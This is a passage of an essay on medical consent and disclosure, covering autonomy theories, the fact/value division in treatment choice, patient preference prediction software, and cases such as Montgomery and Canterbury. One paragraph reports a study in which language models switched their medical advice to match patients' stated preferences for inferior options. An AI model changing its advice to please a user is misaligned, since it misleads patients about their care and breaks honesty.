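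Writers influenced by Kant avoid this result by holding that autonomy must be respected even when doing so benefits no one. Alan Donagan, for example, thought it illegitimate to interfere with people who pursue happiness as they see fit. That principle would apply even if the adviser were perfect. But it is less closely connected to Kant than the frequent citations suggest, because Kant asked whether people could rationally consent to how others treat them, not whether they actually had. An adviser that proposed only what a patient could rationally accept might pass Kant's test while ignoring the patient's actual refusal.

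Self-rule also does not easily explain Eyal's case of a man who refuses an urgent operation because of a simple misunderstanding. His refusal is not autonomous in Beauchamp and Childress's sense, because he does not understand what he is refusing, yet doctors may not force the operation on him.

Some philosophers have argued, in somewhat similar cases, that force is legitimate. Julian Savulescu wrote that force would override only a "mere desire", not a rational one. Joel Feinberg held that the state may prevent people from harming themselves if their conduct is substantially non-voluntary. Eyal also sets out the opposite conclusion, that the practice of honoring refusals is sound but rests on something other than autonomy. A refusal may count even from someone who could not have given valid consent, much as in Estlund's example of sexual contact.

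David Enoch, one of Estlund's critics, has an account of autonomy that fits this case. In Eyal's summary, autonomy is a domain over which a person should remain sovereign and have the final say, even when uninformed or incapacitated. Enoch distinguishes this sovereignty from non-alienation, which is living in line with one's own deepest commitments. An adviser that knew C's commitments perfectly might in principle force her to live by them, which would make her less alienated from her life but end her sovereignty over it.

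Enoch's version gives the right answer about the man who misunderstands, and it does not depend on anyone being wrong about medicine. Eyal objects that it cannot explain where the patient's domain ends. C could decide whether a needle went into her arm, but a patient on the waiting list cannot decide who gets the next kidney. Saying that only the needle falls within the patient's domain restates this difference without explaining it. Something else has to explain the boundary, and the remaining justifications for consent are the obvious candidates.

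### Abuse and trust

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill treat consent as a barrier against assault, deceit, coercion and exploitation. Patients would still need this barrier if advice improved, because a hospital with an infallible diagnostic system could still employ people who lied to patients or took advantage of them. But the account does not cover everything that consent requires. If a patient still misunderstands a serious risk after an excellent explanation, the doctor should try to explain it again, even though there is no abuse to prevent. Defenders of Manson and O'Neill can answer that another reason for consent explains this duty, but then preventing abuse is not the only one.

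O'Neill has also argued that consent helps to restore trust in medicine. People who expect hospitals to treat them by force may ignore medical advice or decline to become organ donors. But this argument makes the wrong of forced treatment depend on the public finding out. If a doctor secretly gave an unwilling patient a drug, the wrong would depend partly on whether the drug left traces in the blood. The argument also implies that the doctor mainly wrongs future patients, when the obvious victim is the one who received the drug. And it may not hold if the adviser is infallible, since people might learn to trust a system of forced treatment that always turned out well.

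Another version of the argument appeals to the trust that patients have already placed in their doctor. A doctor who treats them by force betrays that trust, no matter who finds out or whether the treatment works. However, this argument applies only where there is an existing relationship, and forced treatment by a stranger seems almost as bad.

### Self-ownership and the body

The philosopher John Locke wrote that "every Man has a Property in his own Person". Owners can turn away a visitor who would only do them good, and on this view patients can likewise refuse a surgeon. Self-ownership therefore explains why even safe and beneficial treatment needs permission, and why patients could refuse even a perfect adviser's recommendation.

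Self-ownership is less helpful on other points. Trespass on property does not usually come in degrees, but touching someone's genitals without consent is much worse than touching their elbow. Doctors must explain an operation to the patient beforehand, whereas property rights seldom oblige anyone to explain things to the owner. Eyal's main objection, which he also makes about sovereignty, is that if self-ownership just means that people have the final say over themselves, it restates the rule it was supposed to justify.

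The appeal to personal integrity begins from the special relation people have to their bodies. Gerald Dworkin observed that someone who dislikes the house an architect has built can move out, but "I cannot move from my body." This relation explains better than ownership does why some intrusions are worse than others. Touching a person's cheek is a smaller intrusion than touching somewhere more private, and Judith Thomson noted that even touching someone's shoes against their will is a slight intrusion.

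Eyal asks how far physical intrusion can explain why it is wrong to ignore a patient's refusal. Suppose a doctor could cure an unwilling patient with a magic wand, without cutting the skin. If that would still be wrong, physical intrusion alone cannot explain why. If it would be acceptable, the account seems to miss part of what is wrong with ignoring a refusal. A similar question arises about threatening patients with fines until they move their bodies as the doctor wants.

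These bodily grounds explain C's case well, since dialysis against her will would have meant needles and perhaps restraint. They are also the hardest to apply to politics. Voters who reject an accurate forecast about a housing law are not protecting their bodies from interference. Compulsory vaccination does involve the body, but the right to bodily integrity belongs to each individual, not to the electorate. It would therefore count against a majority that wanted to vaccinate an unwilling person just as it would against an expert.

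### Non-domination

The remaining reason to let patients refuse sound advice is that nobody should live under another person's arbitrary control. Philosophers often use this idea, called non-domination, when discussing politics and sexual ethics. Bioethicists rarely do, though it suits medicine quite well. Patients depend heavily on doctors, who know much more than they do, and the power to refuse gives patients some control over what happens to them. The idea may also explain why research subjects can withdraw from a study at any time, even if they agreed at the start to give up other protections.

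This objection would apply even if the adviser were infallible, because a patient who has to accept whatever the adviser decides is under the adviser's control, even if every decision is excellent and well meant. The argument does not depend on the decisions being about the patient's body, so it applies to governments as well as hospitals.

The main difficulty is that consent is not the only way to prevent arbitrary control. Eyal considers doctors who are monitored too closely to mistreat patients with impunity. These doctors would apparently dominate nobody, yet most people think they would still need consent. One possible reply is that monitoring only moves power from the doctors to their monitors, unless patients have some control over the monitors too. Citizens who are told that courts and auditors will supervise an AI system with power over them can reply in the same way, by asking who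 appoints the supervisors and who can remove them.

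## Medical facts and the patient's values

Doctors and ethicists often try to avoid a contest between expert and patient by giving each a different job. The doctor supplies the prognosis and the options, and the patient decides how much the possible outcomes matter. Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel (1992), in *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship*, quote several defenders of this "division of labor" between facts and values. One of them, David Eddy, splits a medical decision into two steps, the first based on evidence and the second on personal preference. He writes of the second step, "What matters is what Mrs. Smith thinks."

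The division between medical facts and the patient's values would explain how C could have accepted her consultant's prognosis and still refused dialysis. It would also limit what a more accurate adviser could claim, since better forecasts improve only the doctor's part of the decision.

### Four models of the relationship

The Emanuels imagine how four kinds of doctor would advise a 43-year-old woman with a breast tumour that has not spread to her lymph nodes. She has recently divorced and gone back to work. The evidence at the time showed that removing the lump and giving radiation led to the same survival as removing the breast, but the evidence on adding chemotherapy was mixed.

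| Model | How the doctor sees the patient's values | Advice on chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Objective, and the same as the doctor's | Have it, because a few hard months are worth the possible extra years |
| Informative | Fixed, and known to the patient | No recommendation, only the conflicting studies and the offer of a place in a trial |
| Interpretive | Unclear or conflicting, so the patient needs help to work them out | Skip it, because she has too much else to deal with for a doubtful benefit |
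| Deliberative | Open to change through discussion | Join a trial, partly to help women who fall ill later |

All four doctors have the same studies, but the three who make a recommendation recommend different things. The paternalistic doctor gives most weight to extra years of life, the interpretive doctor gives most weight to the patient's new job and state of mind, and the deliberative doctor gives some weight to other women.

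The informative model is the purest form of the division of labour. Emanuel and Emanuel think it has come to dominate bioethics and the law, but they reject it in favour of the deliberative model, in which the doctor argues for some health-related values over others. They discuss the obvious objection that medical training gives doctors no special knowledge of how health ranks against everything else a person cares about. They reply that the deliberative doctor only tries to persuade and leaves the decision to the patient. The informative, interpretive and deliberative models differ on how far a doctor should influence a patient's values, but all leave the patient free to refuse.

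### Surgery or speech

The best-known worked example of the division concerns cancer of the larynx. In *Speech and Survival*, McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) considered patients whose tumour had fixed the vocal cords in place without spreading further. About 60 per cent of those who had the larynx removed were alive three years later, but they lost normal speech. Radiation preserved normal or nearly normal speech, but only 30 to 40 per cent survived that long.

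Give life with normal speech a value of 1 and death a value of 0. Let *v* be the value that a particular patient puts on life without normal speech. If the survival rate with radiation is 35 per cent, the expected value of each treatment is

surgery: 0.60 × *v*

radiation: 0.35 × 1 = 0.35.

Surgery is the better choice if *v* is greater than 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58. A patient whose *v* is 0.58 is indifferent between living without speech for certain and a gamble with a 58 per cent chance of life with speech and a 42 per cent chance of death.

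The threshold depends on the medical facts. It is 0.50 if radiation saves 30 per cent of patients and 0.67 if it saves 40 per cent, so a better forecast would help a patient whose *v* is 0.6. But anywhere in that range, a patient with a *v* of 0.9 should choose surgery and one with a *v* of 0.4 should choose radiation, so a better forecast would not change either decision. A doctor who knew the survival rates perfectly would still not know the patient's *v*.

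McNeil and colleagues interviewed 37 healthy volunteers, 12 firefighters and 25 business executives, about how they valued speech and length of life. From the answers they calculated that about 20 per cent would choose radiation over surgery to keep their voices. A doctor who recommended surgery to everyone because it saved more lives would have given those people the wrong advice by their own standards.

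Wise, Fried and colleagues objected in the journal's correspondence pages that none of the volunteers had the disease. People may value speech differently when they are in danger of dying, so the figure of 20 per cent is an unreliable estimate for real patients, though the objection does not affect the arithmetic.

New medical facts also removed most of the conflict between living and speaking for many patients. *Concurrent Chemo and Radiotherapy* (Forastiere and colleagues, 2003) describes a later trial that compared surgery with chemotherapy followed by radiation. Two-year survival was 68 per cent in both groups, and 64 per cent of the patients who had the non-surgical treatment kept their larynx.

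### How well doctors judge what patients want

A doctor who could reliably guess *v* might not need to ask, but the evidence suggests that doctors often guess badly. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012) report in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* that doctors believed 71 per cent of breast cancer patients would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but 7 per cent did. Doctors also thought 96 per cent of patients considering chemotherapy would give top priority to living as long as possible, and 59 per cent did.

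Mulley and colleagues call this kind of error a preference misdiagnosis. They imagine two women who have unnecessary breast surgery. Linda has surgery because the hospital mixed up her biopsy results. She never had cancer, and the hospital starts an inquiry when the mistake is discovered. Susan is 78, has heart failure as well as cancer, and learns afterwards from a friend that she could have taken hormone therapy instead. She would have preferred that, but nobody at the hospital finds out, so nobody learns from the mistake.

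Medical records can also misstate patients' preferences. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a review of intensive care, cites a study in which the orders in patients' records matched their expressed wishes for end-of-life care only 30.2 per cent of the time.

Patients also change their minds when they learn more. Mulley and colleagues cite a study of benign prostate disease in which 40 per cent fewer men preferred surgery once they knew about its sexual side effects. In a British trial, 48 per cent of women with abnormal menstrual bleeding had surgery under usual care. The figure fell to 38 per cent among women who received information about their options and an interview about what they wanted. (Two of the three authors had paid work or royalties connected with decision aids, tools that help patients choose.)

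Decision aids set out the options with their benefits and harms and help patients work out how much each of these matters to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), the latest Cochrane review, covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. Patients who used an aid scored about 12 points higher on knowledge tests marked out of 100 and were nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. They were also 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, though the reviewers were only moderately certain of this result. If 30 in 100 patients would make such a choice under usual care, about 52 would do so with an aid.

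Decision aids made no difference to how much patients regretted their decisions. This counts against the argument that patient choice leaves people more satisfied. It counts less against the view that a treatment should fit the patient's values, since people may not regret an outcome if they don't know about the alternative, as Susan didn't before she spoke to her friend.

### Where the division breaks down

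Patients hear only the medical facts that someone has selected for them. McNeil and colleagues reported survival at three years, and the informative doctor in the Emanuels' example quotes it at ten. A patient who mainly hopes to see a grandchild born in the spring needs to know the chance of living until then. Whether a doctor quotes deaths or survivors can also affect what patients decide. Treatment thresholds involve values as well. A committee that decides how high blood pressure must be before doctors treat it has to weigh the strokes it would prevent against the side effects for people who would never have had one. A doctor who decides that a treatment is clinically indicated also makes a value judgment, because judging overall benefit requires deciding how much each benefit and harm matters.

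AI advisers face the same problem. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes an experiment that gave four language models clinical cases with a statement of the patient's values, such as a preference for quality of life over length of life. In a control condition, the statement said only that the patient had expressed no specific preferences. The models still had to make a main recommendation and score how aggressive it was. A recommendation made this way depends on priorities that did not come from the patient.

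Defenders of the division can answer that some facts do not depend on anyone's preferences. The 60 per cent survival rate after surgery, for example, is the same however much anyone values speech. A doctor can give survival rates for several periods and explain the assumptions behind a threshold, and the patient can ask for more information or get a second opinion. If the doctor's values have influenced the recommendation, the patient can still reject it, although she cannot choose an option that nobody mentions. The division is therefore more convincing as a rule about who makes the final decision than as a claim that facts and values can be fully separated.

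Many patients also do not have settled preferences to report. The Emanuels describe a 65-year-old woman who had firmly decided against more chemotherapy if her leukaemia returned. It came back a few months before her first grandchild was due, and she no longer knew what she wanted. Asking her to state her values so that the doctor could apply them would not have helped. In the interpretive and deliberative models, the doctor helps the patient form a view.

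That help carries a risk, which the Emanuels acknowledge. Doctors with little time may present their own values as the patient's, and a frightened patient may accept them. AI advisers may make the opposite mistake. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) reports that by the fifth turn of conversations with simulated patients and caregivers, language models had switched their advice in 14.5 per cent of cases if the patient was neutral and in 45.3 per cent if the patient had expressed a preference for an inferior option. To help patients discover what they want, an adviser ought to change its recommendation if a patient explains that she would hate to lose her voice, because that is new information about *v*, but not merely because she likes one of the options. It should never change its estimate of the survival rate to please her.

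Patients can also be wrong about what will satisfy them. Someone may expect life without speech to be unbearable and find after a year that it is tolerable. Suppose a patient's *v* is 0.5 before treatment but would rise to 0.8 if she lived without speech for a while. Surgery is worth 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30 by her present values, less than the 0.35 for radiation, but it is worth 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48 by her later values, which makes radiation the worse choice.

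Evidence about how people adapt is itself a medical fact. If most people who lose their voices end up minding it less than they expected, the doctor should say so. The patient can then revise her *v*, or decide she does not want to become a person who no longer minds. She cannot learn from a survey of former patients whether her present values or the ones she would have after adapting should count. She may also have reasons unrelated to satisfaction, such as a religious duty. And the evidence on preference misdiagnosis gives little reason to think doctors would predict her satisfaction better than she would.

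### Software that predicts a patient's choice

James Weinstein, a surgeon and former hospital chief executive, argues in *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (2026) that AI can calculate probabilities but cannot determine what they mean to a particular person. Researchers have been working on software that would at least estimate this, mainly for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. In many countries, relatives are supposed to use "substituted judgement" for such patients, deciding as the patient would have decided. A systematic review cited in *Paediatric Preference Prediction* found that relatives were wrong about a third of the time, and software might do better. One reason for the errors may be relatives' own values, which seemed to influence what they recommended for people with dementia in a study described in Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect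 Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026).

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would survey large numbers of people about their age, education, religion, attitudes and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would relate their treatment choices to these characteristics. Doctors could then enter an unconscious patient's details and get the probability that this patient would want a given treatment.

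Critics objected that such a prediction would treat the patient as a typical member of a group. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a personalised version that would use a language model further trained on the patient's own emails, medical records or interviews. The team has not yet finished and tested a full prototype.

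Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler system in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, using data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing. They trained three models to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One used demographic facts, another used information likely to appear in medical records, and the third used richer data about personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners. Accuracy reached 70.6 per cent, so the models were still wrong about roughly three people in ten on a single question with two possible answers.

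Earp and colleagues also cite a study by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who interviewed 1,052 people and used a language model to simulate each of them. The simulations matched people's answers to a general social survey about 85 per cent as well as those people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, for instance, the simulations would have got about 68 per cent right. The questions were not about medical treatment, but the result suggests that a language model can learn a good deal about someone's values from a long interview.

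In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that if a patient's messages contain real evidence of what she wanted, relatives and doctors can read it for themselves. If the messages contain no such evidence, a personalised predictor will not help. This seems too quick, because the evidence may be scattered through thirty years of correspondence that no relative has time to read. But the argument does suggest a sensible use for the software, which is to find the evidence and show it to the family. Earp and colleagues describe a predictor that cites an old email in which a man said he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. The family can check the email and judge whether he meant it.

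The errors may well shrink as models improve, but other problems concern what the software is designed to predict. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. A model trained on those records could predict these patients' choices accurately and still misrepresent a fear of neglect as a wish for more treatment.

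Earp and colleagues would rather predict a person's deeper values than the choice the person would have made. A patient who always refused drips because of a morbid fear of needles might then receive one while unconscious. This is reasonable if she cannot be asked, but it would be a dangerous rule for a patient who can answer. Julian Savulescu, a co-author of the paper, distinguishes rational desires from "mere" desires, and a predictor built on that distinction could indicate to doctors that a conscious patient's refusal did not express her real values.

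### Predicting a choice and having the right to make it

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that people should act on the answer. Better software helps only with the factual question. The moral claim applies because the patient can no longer choose.

If a patient can choose, a prediction of her choice does not replace her decision, however accurate it is. A husband may be nearly certain how his wife will vote, but he is not allowed to fill in her ballot. A man who correctly predicts that a woman would agree to sex does not have her consent until she gives it. Consent is an act that gives someone else a permission they did not have before. A patient who is asked for consent can also ask another question, set a condition or make a choice nobody expected. A perfect predictor might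 foresee all of this, but knowing that a patient will consent tomorrow does not give a surgeon permission to operate today.

A prediction can still be useful to a patient with capacity. A doctor might tell her that people with her priorities usually choose radiation and ask whether that sounds right. Mulley and colleagues similarly recommend that doctors start from data about what patients tend to want and then revise their guess in conversation. The danger is that people will stop discussing the choice once they have a number. Critics of the personalised predictor fear that families will find its prediction hard to resist, and Earp and colleagues accept that relatives and doctors must remain responsible for the decision.

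### Citizens' aims and experts' means

The philosopher Thomas Christiano has proposed a similar division of labour for democracy, in which citizens choose society's aims and politicians, officials and experts work out the means. Under a proposal sometimes called values-only voting, people would vote on aims and leave policies to specialists. The Emanuels also compare medicine to government, likening the interpretive doctor to a cabinet minister advising a head of state. Values-only voting is attractive because voters would not need to understand economics, and an AI system that accurately forecast the effects of policies could take over much of the experts' work without choosing anyone's goals.

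The political version runs into the same difficulties as the medical one. A forecast of how a housing law will affect rents may cover two years or twenty, and it may describe the average tenant or the poorest. Whoever chooses the figure has already partly decided whose interests matter. Voters often find out how much they value a public service only when they learn what it costs, and they can be wrong about which policies they will later be glad to have.

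A list of aims is also not enough to determine a policy. A cancer patient who says she values both survival and speech, but survival more, has still not chosen a treatment, because the choice depends on whether her *v* is above or below 0.58. Similarly, voters who rank affordable housing above open countryside have not told planners how many fields to build on. Officials or software would have to decide how much countryside to give up for housing, which is much of the political decision.

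Patients also have a say in the means of treatment, not only its aims. Mary Schloendorff went to hospital to get better, but she still had a right to refuse an operation. Citizens who could choose only aims would have no such right. A government could reduce crime by imprisoning suspects without trial, and voters would not have approved of this merely by putting safety first on their ballots.

Supporters of the division could require officials to publish the weights they use and let voters reject policies whose methods they find unacceptable. Both changes would be improvements, but citizens would then have to judge policies as well as aims, and would again need much of the knowledge the division was meant to spare them.

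## What doctors must tell patients and what they may withhold

The right to decide is of little use to patients who do not know their options and the risks. Nadine Montgomery, who was expecting her first baby in 1999, was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to make babies large, especially across the shoulders. There was a 9 to 10 per cent chance that her baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth, an emergency called shoulder dystocia. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention this risk, although Montgomery had told her more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. Montgomery could have had a caesarean section if she had asked for one. The baby's shoulders did stick, and it took twelve minutes to free him. Lack of oxygen left him with cerebral palsy. A planned caesarean would have prevented his injuries.

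The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) includes the obstetrician Dr McLellan's explanation for not telling her patient about the risk of a grave injury to the baby. She thought the risk was very small. She also believed that if she mentioned such risks "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she thought was not in mothers' interests.

McLellan never overruled her patient, but she could predict what Montgomery would choose with the information and without it, so by deciding what to tell her, she also decided how the baby would be delivered. Anyone who can make both predictions and controls what the other person hears has the same power, and can use it without lying or even choosing flattering words. Better predictions make this power more reliable, so concealment by a very capable adviser is especially worrying.

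### Three standards of disclosure

Eyal's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three legal standards for what doctors must tell patients. The professional standard requires them to disclose whatever doctors conventionally disclose. The reasonable person standard requires them to disclose whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant. The individual standard requires them to disclose whatever the particular patient would find relevant, given her own, perhaps unreasonable, idea of a good life.

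Montgomery lost in two Scottish courts, which applied the professional standard. A doctor met that standard if a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what the doctor had done. The health board's experts accepted McLellan's decision not to warn Montgomery, and one of them gave the same reason McLellan had, that warnings would make most women request caesareans.

In the United States, the D.C. Circuit had rejected this standard decades earlier, in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury was a nineteen-year-old FBI typist who had spinal surgery for back pain. His surgeon, William Spence, did not tell him that about one per cent of such operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied, "not anymore than any other operation". Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the day after the surgery, and within hours he could not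 move his legs. He still needed crutches nine years later, and it was never clear whether the surgery or the fall had caused his injuries. Spence thought it bad practice to mention the risk, partly because doing so might deter patients from surgery they needed.

Judge Spottswood Robinson doubted that doctors had any real custom about what to disclose. He feared that those who testified to one would merely be stating their own opinions. Tying the duty to disclose to custom would also let doctors decide what patients may know. The UK Supreme Court later added that when doctors disagree about disclosure, they often disagree about how much respect patients deserve rather than about medical science.

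Robinson's court held that doctors must disclose a risk if it would probably matter to a reasonable person in the patient's circumstances, as far as the doctor knows or should know them. Robinson accepted that a purely individual standard would suit patients best, but thought it unfair to make doctors guess at each patient's priorities. To prove causation, Canterbury similarly had to show that a prudent person in his position would have refused the operation if warned, because hindsight might distort an injured patient's account of what he would have chosen. This protects doctors from unfair claims, but a patient who would have refused for sincere but unusual reasons can go uninformed and still lose the case.

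In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court adopted the reasonable person standard and added part of the individual one. A risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should reasonably know, that the particular patient would probably consider it significant. The addition came from the Australian case *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), in which a woman who was blind in one eye had an operation that put the other at risk. Doctors are still not responsible for concerns they could not have discovered, but they now have a good reason to ask patients what concerns them.

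The judges also held that a risk's percentage alone does not determine whether it is material. The Scottish courts had focused on the risk of grave injury to the baby. Even if the shoulders stuck, the chance of nerve damage to the arm was about one in 500, and the chance of cerebral palsy or death was lower still. The Supreme Court focused on the 9 to 10 per cent chance that the shoulders would stick, an emergency that could mean traumatic procedures for the mother. Lady Hale wrote that McLellan's preference for vaginal birth "does not look like a purely medical judgment", and that patients may apply their own values to such a choice.

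The court acknowledged the objections that consultations are short and that doctors might practise defensively. It replied that doctors in a hurry are the ones who most need a legal duty to stop and talk. It also said that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by bombarding a patient with technical details and collecting a signature.

Manson and O'Neill, who see consent as a barrier against abuse, argue that patients need only have ready access to the information in case they suspect something is wrong. Montgomery's case shows the weakness of this view, because patients will find it hard to ask about a danger they have never heard of. McLellan, her obstetrician, said she would have explained shoulder dystocia if Montgomery had asked about specific risks.

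### Which alternatives a doctor must mention

*Montgomery* also requires doctors to tell patients about reasonable alternatives to the treatment they recommend. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court settled who decides which alternatives are reasonable. Neil McCulloch, aged 39, went into hospital with chest pains in 2012. His cardiologist did not suggest an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen, because he had no pain when she saw him and no clear diagnosis of inflammation around the heart. He died the day after he went home. His family argued that he would have taken the drug if she had mentioned it, and would have lived.

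Some doctors would have prescribed the drug, but a responsible body of opinion supported the cardiologist, and the court held that this was enough. It gave the example of a doctor who knows of ten possible treatments and judges only four reasonable. If responsible colleagues would support that judgment, she must discuss those four, along with the option of no treatment if that is also reasonable, but she need not mention the other six. The judges did not want doctors to have to describe treatments they thought inappropriate, or patients to be overwhelmed with options.

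The family's lawyers told the UK Supreme Court, with some justification, that a judgment about suitability contains values the patient may not share, and that a doctor who filters the options limits the patient's choice. Under the court's ruling, a doctor may leave out a treatment even if another responsible body of doctors favours it, so two patients with the same illness can hear different lists. A second opinion would help, but patients are unlikely to ask for one unless they suspect that something is missing. The ruling would probably not have protected McLellan, because she would have performed a caesarean on request and so could hardly have called it unreasonable.

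### Therapeutic privilege

A doctor may withhold even a material risk if the doctor reasonably believes that disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health. This limited exception is called therapeutic privilege. The D.C. Circuit had in mind patients who become so ill or distraught at the news that they cannot decide rationally, and patients whose treatment would suffer or who might be harmed psychologically. The doctor must base this belief on sound medical judgment and produce the evidence for it, because usually only the doctor has any. Robinson found no evidence that Canterbury was so fragile, and noted that Spence could in any case have told Canterbury's mother.

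British doctors work under a similar rule. In the General Medical Council's guidance, *Decision making and consent*, "serious harm" means more than the patient becoming upset, refusing treatment or choosing an alternative. Doctors considering withholding information should take legal advice.

Both courts ruled that doctors may not use the privilege simply to prevent a refusal. Robinson warned that the privilege might otherwise "devour the disclosure rule itself". Doctors have to disclose a risk because it could affect the patient's decision, so letting them withhold it for fear of that effect would exempt every risk they have a duty to disclose.

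The privilege to withhold information covers harm that the information does directly and the patient does not choose, such as a breakdown on hearing a prognosis. It does not cover harm that results from a patient's considered choice, even though refusing treatment can damage health far more than bad news can. C, for example, died after she refused dialysis, but that was her decision to make. The difference is harder to see when distress affects a patient's ability to choose, and a doctor who wants a particular answer may too easily mistake an unwelcome one for panic.

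The American Medical Association (AMA) is now stricter than the courts about withholding information, though its 1847 code gave doctors a "sacred duty" to avoid discouraging the patient. Under the AMA's *Withholding Information from Patients* (2022), it is unacceptable to withhold information without the patient's knowledge or consent, except in an emergency when the patient cannot decide. Doctors may delay disclosure but need a definite plan for completing it. The AMA's ethics council admitted in 2006 that little was known about how much alarming information harms patients. It also warned that patients who discover that information was hidden from them may lose trust in the whole profession.

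Carr (2023) notes in *The 'therapeutic privilege exception'* that the exception rarely comes up and even more rarely succeeds as a defence. Doctors may still withhold information often, because patients cannot sue over withheld information they never find out about.

### What doctors told people with cancer

Donald Oken's 1961 survey of 219 Chicago physicians found that 90 per cent generally did not tell patients they had cancer. The public was more in favour of telling them. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* cites a 1962 survey for the American Cancer Society in which 60 per cent clearly thought that a person with cancer should be told.

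Novack and colleagues repeated Oken's questionnaire in 1977 with doctors at a university hospital. They reported in *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979) that 97 per cent of the 264 who replied preferred to tell patients their diagnosis. They had approached 699 doctors, and those who favoured openness may have been more likely to answer. But even if all the others had opposed telling patients, about 37 per cent of the 699 would have been in favour, far more than in 1961.

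Doctors remained much less open about how long patients had left. For *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer Near the End of Life* (2001), researchers asked doctors what they would say if a dying patient requested an estimate. The survey covered 258 doctors who had referred 326 patients to hospice care, according to UChicago Medicine's *Few physicians share prognosis with dying cancer patients*. The doctors would have given their real estimate in only 37 per cent of cases, no estimate in 23 per cent, and a deliberately inaccurate one, usually too hopeful, in 40 per cent. A patient who thinks she has a year may accept treatment that she would refuse if she knew she had a month.

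Lipkin defended some deception in *On Telling Patients the Truth*. He argued that doctors can seldom tell the whole truth, and that a deception should be judged by whether it is meant to benefit the patient or the doctor. Doctors can indeed seldom tell the whole truth, but that justifies only omissions, not false statements. Judging deception by its intent would excuse McLellan, who believed she was acting in mothers' interests. Other doctors who conceal information often mean well too. *Attitudes of Physicians in Jordan Towards Non-Disclosure of Health Information* reports that doctors in Amman who were not always truthful tended to think withholding a diagnosis was ethical and good for patients' health.

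### Warnings that cause symptoms

Sometimes a warning causes the harm it describes. In the nocebo effect, patients develop a symptom, or have it more severely, because they expect it. If a tablet makes 4 patients in 100 feel sick when they aren't warned about sickness and 10 in 100 when they are, the doctor cannot tell patients about the risk without increasing it.

Eyal reports that most philosophers who have considered the problem would let doctors withhold some information when a severe nocebo effect is predictable and unavoidable. This fits the reasoning behind therapeutic privilege, since the harm comes from hearing the warning and not from the patient's choice. But a patient might prefer a different tablet even if the risk were only 4 per cent, and if she takes this one without a warning and feels sick, she may not realise why. The case for withholding information is also weakest for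 the gravest risks, such as spinal injury, because expecting them does not cause them.

Some mild side effects are more likely when patients expect them, so a doctor's duty to inform can conflict with the duty to avoid harm. The doctor can often avoid this conflict by explaining it to the patient and asking whether they want to hear about those side effects. A patient who says no has consented to not being told.

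### Patients who ask not to know and families who ask for silence

Patients can also decline more serious information. The judges in *Montgomery* accepted that a doctor need not discuss risks with a patient who makes it clear that she would rather not, just as she may ignore the leaflet that comes with her medicine. If the right to disclosure exists for the patient's sake, she should be able to give it up, but she does not know exactly what she is giving up. Someone who asks to be spared the details may be thinking of scalpels and stitches, not a one per cent chance of paralysis. It helps if she can change her mind at any time, and Eyal finds waivers of that kind relatively easy to accept. A patient who declines information may still want to make the decision herself.

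Under the GMC's guidance, doctors may not withhold information from a patient because someone close to the patient asks them to. The AMA lets doctors inform a relative instead of the patient, but only if the patient genuinely wants this.

Defenders of family requests can argue that these rules are based on an individualism many patients do not share. In *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Korean-American and Mexican-American participants were more likely than Black or white Americans to want families to make medical decisions. Miyata, Tachimori and colleagues surveyed 246 voters in Tokyo for *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis* (2004). Of those who wanted to hear a full diagnosis without delay, 66 per cent would still have accepted their family's decision about whether to tell them.

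Surveys give doctors reason to ask patients what they want to know instead of assuming that they want silence. In *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, a study from an Islamic cultural context, 84 per cent of patients thought doctors should disclose the diagnosis, but only 36 per cent favoured disclosing a poor prognosis. A rule of always telling or never telling would go against the wishes of many of them. Doctors may also overestimate how many patients want their families to take control. In *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care*, only one patient (0.3 per cent) would have left a cancer diagnosis to the family, but 13.6 per cent of doctors thought their patients preferred this.

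It is best to ask patients before their test results arrive whether they want to know them, as the AMA recommends. A doctor who asks only after a scan shows a tumour has already hinted that the news is bad.

### Officials who fear the public's reaction

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that falsehood can be useful to people as a kind of medicine, which only doctors should handle, and concludes that rulers may lie for the good of the city. Modern doctors have lost most of the permission to lie that Plato used as his model for rulers.

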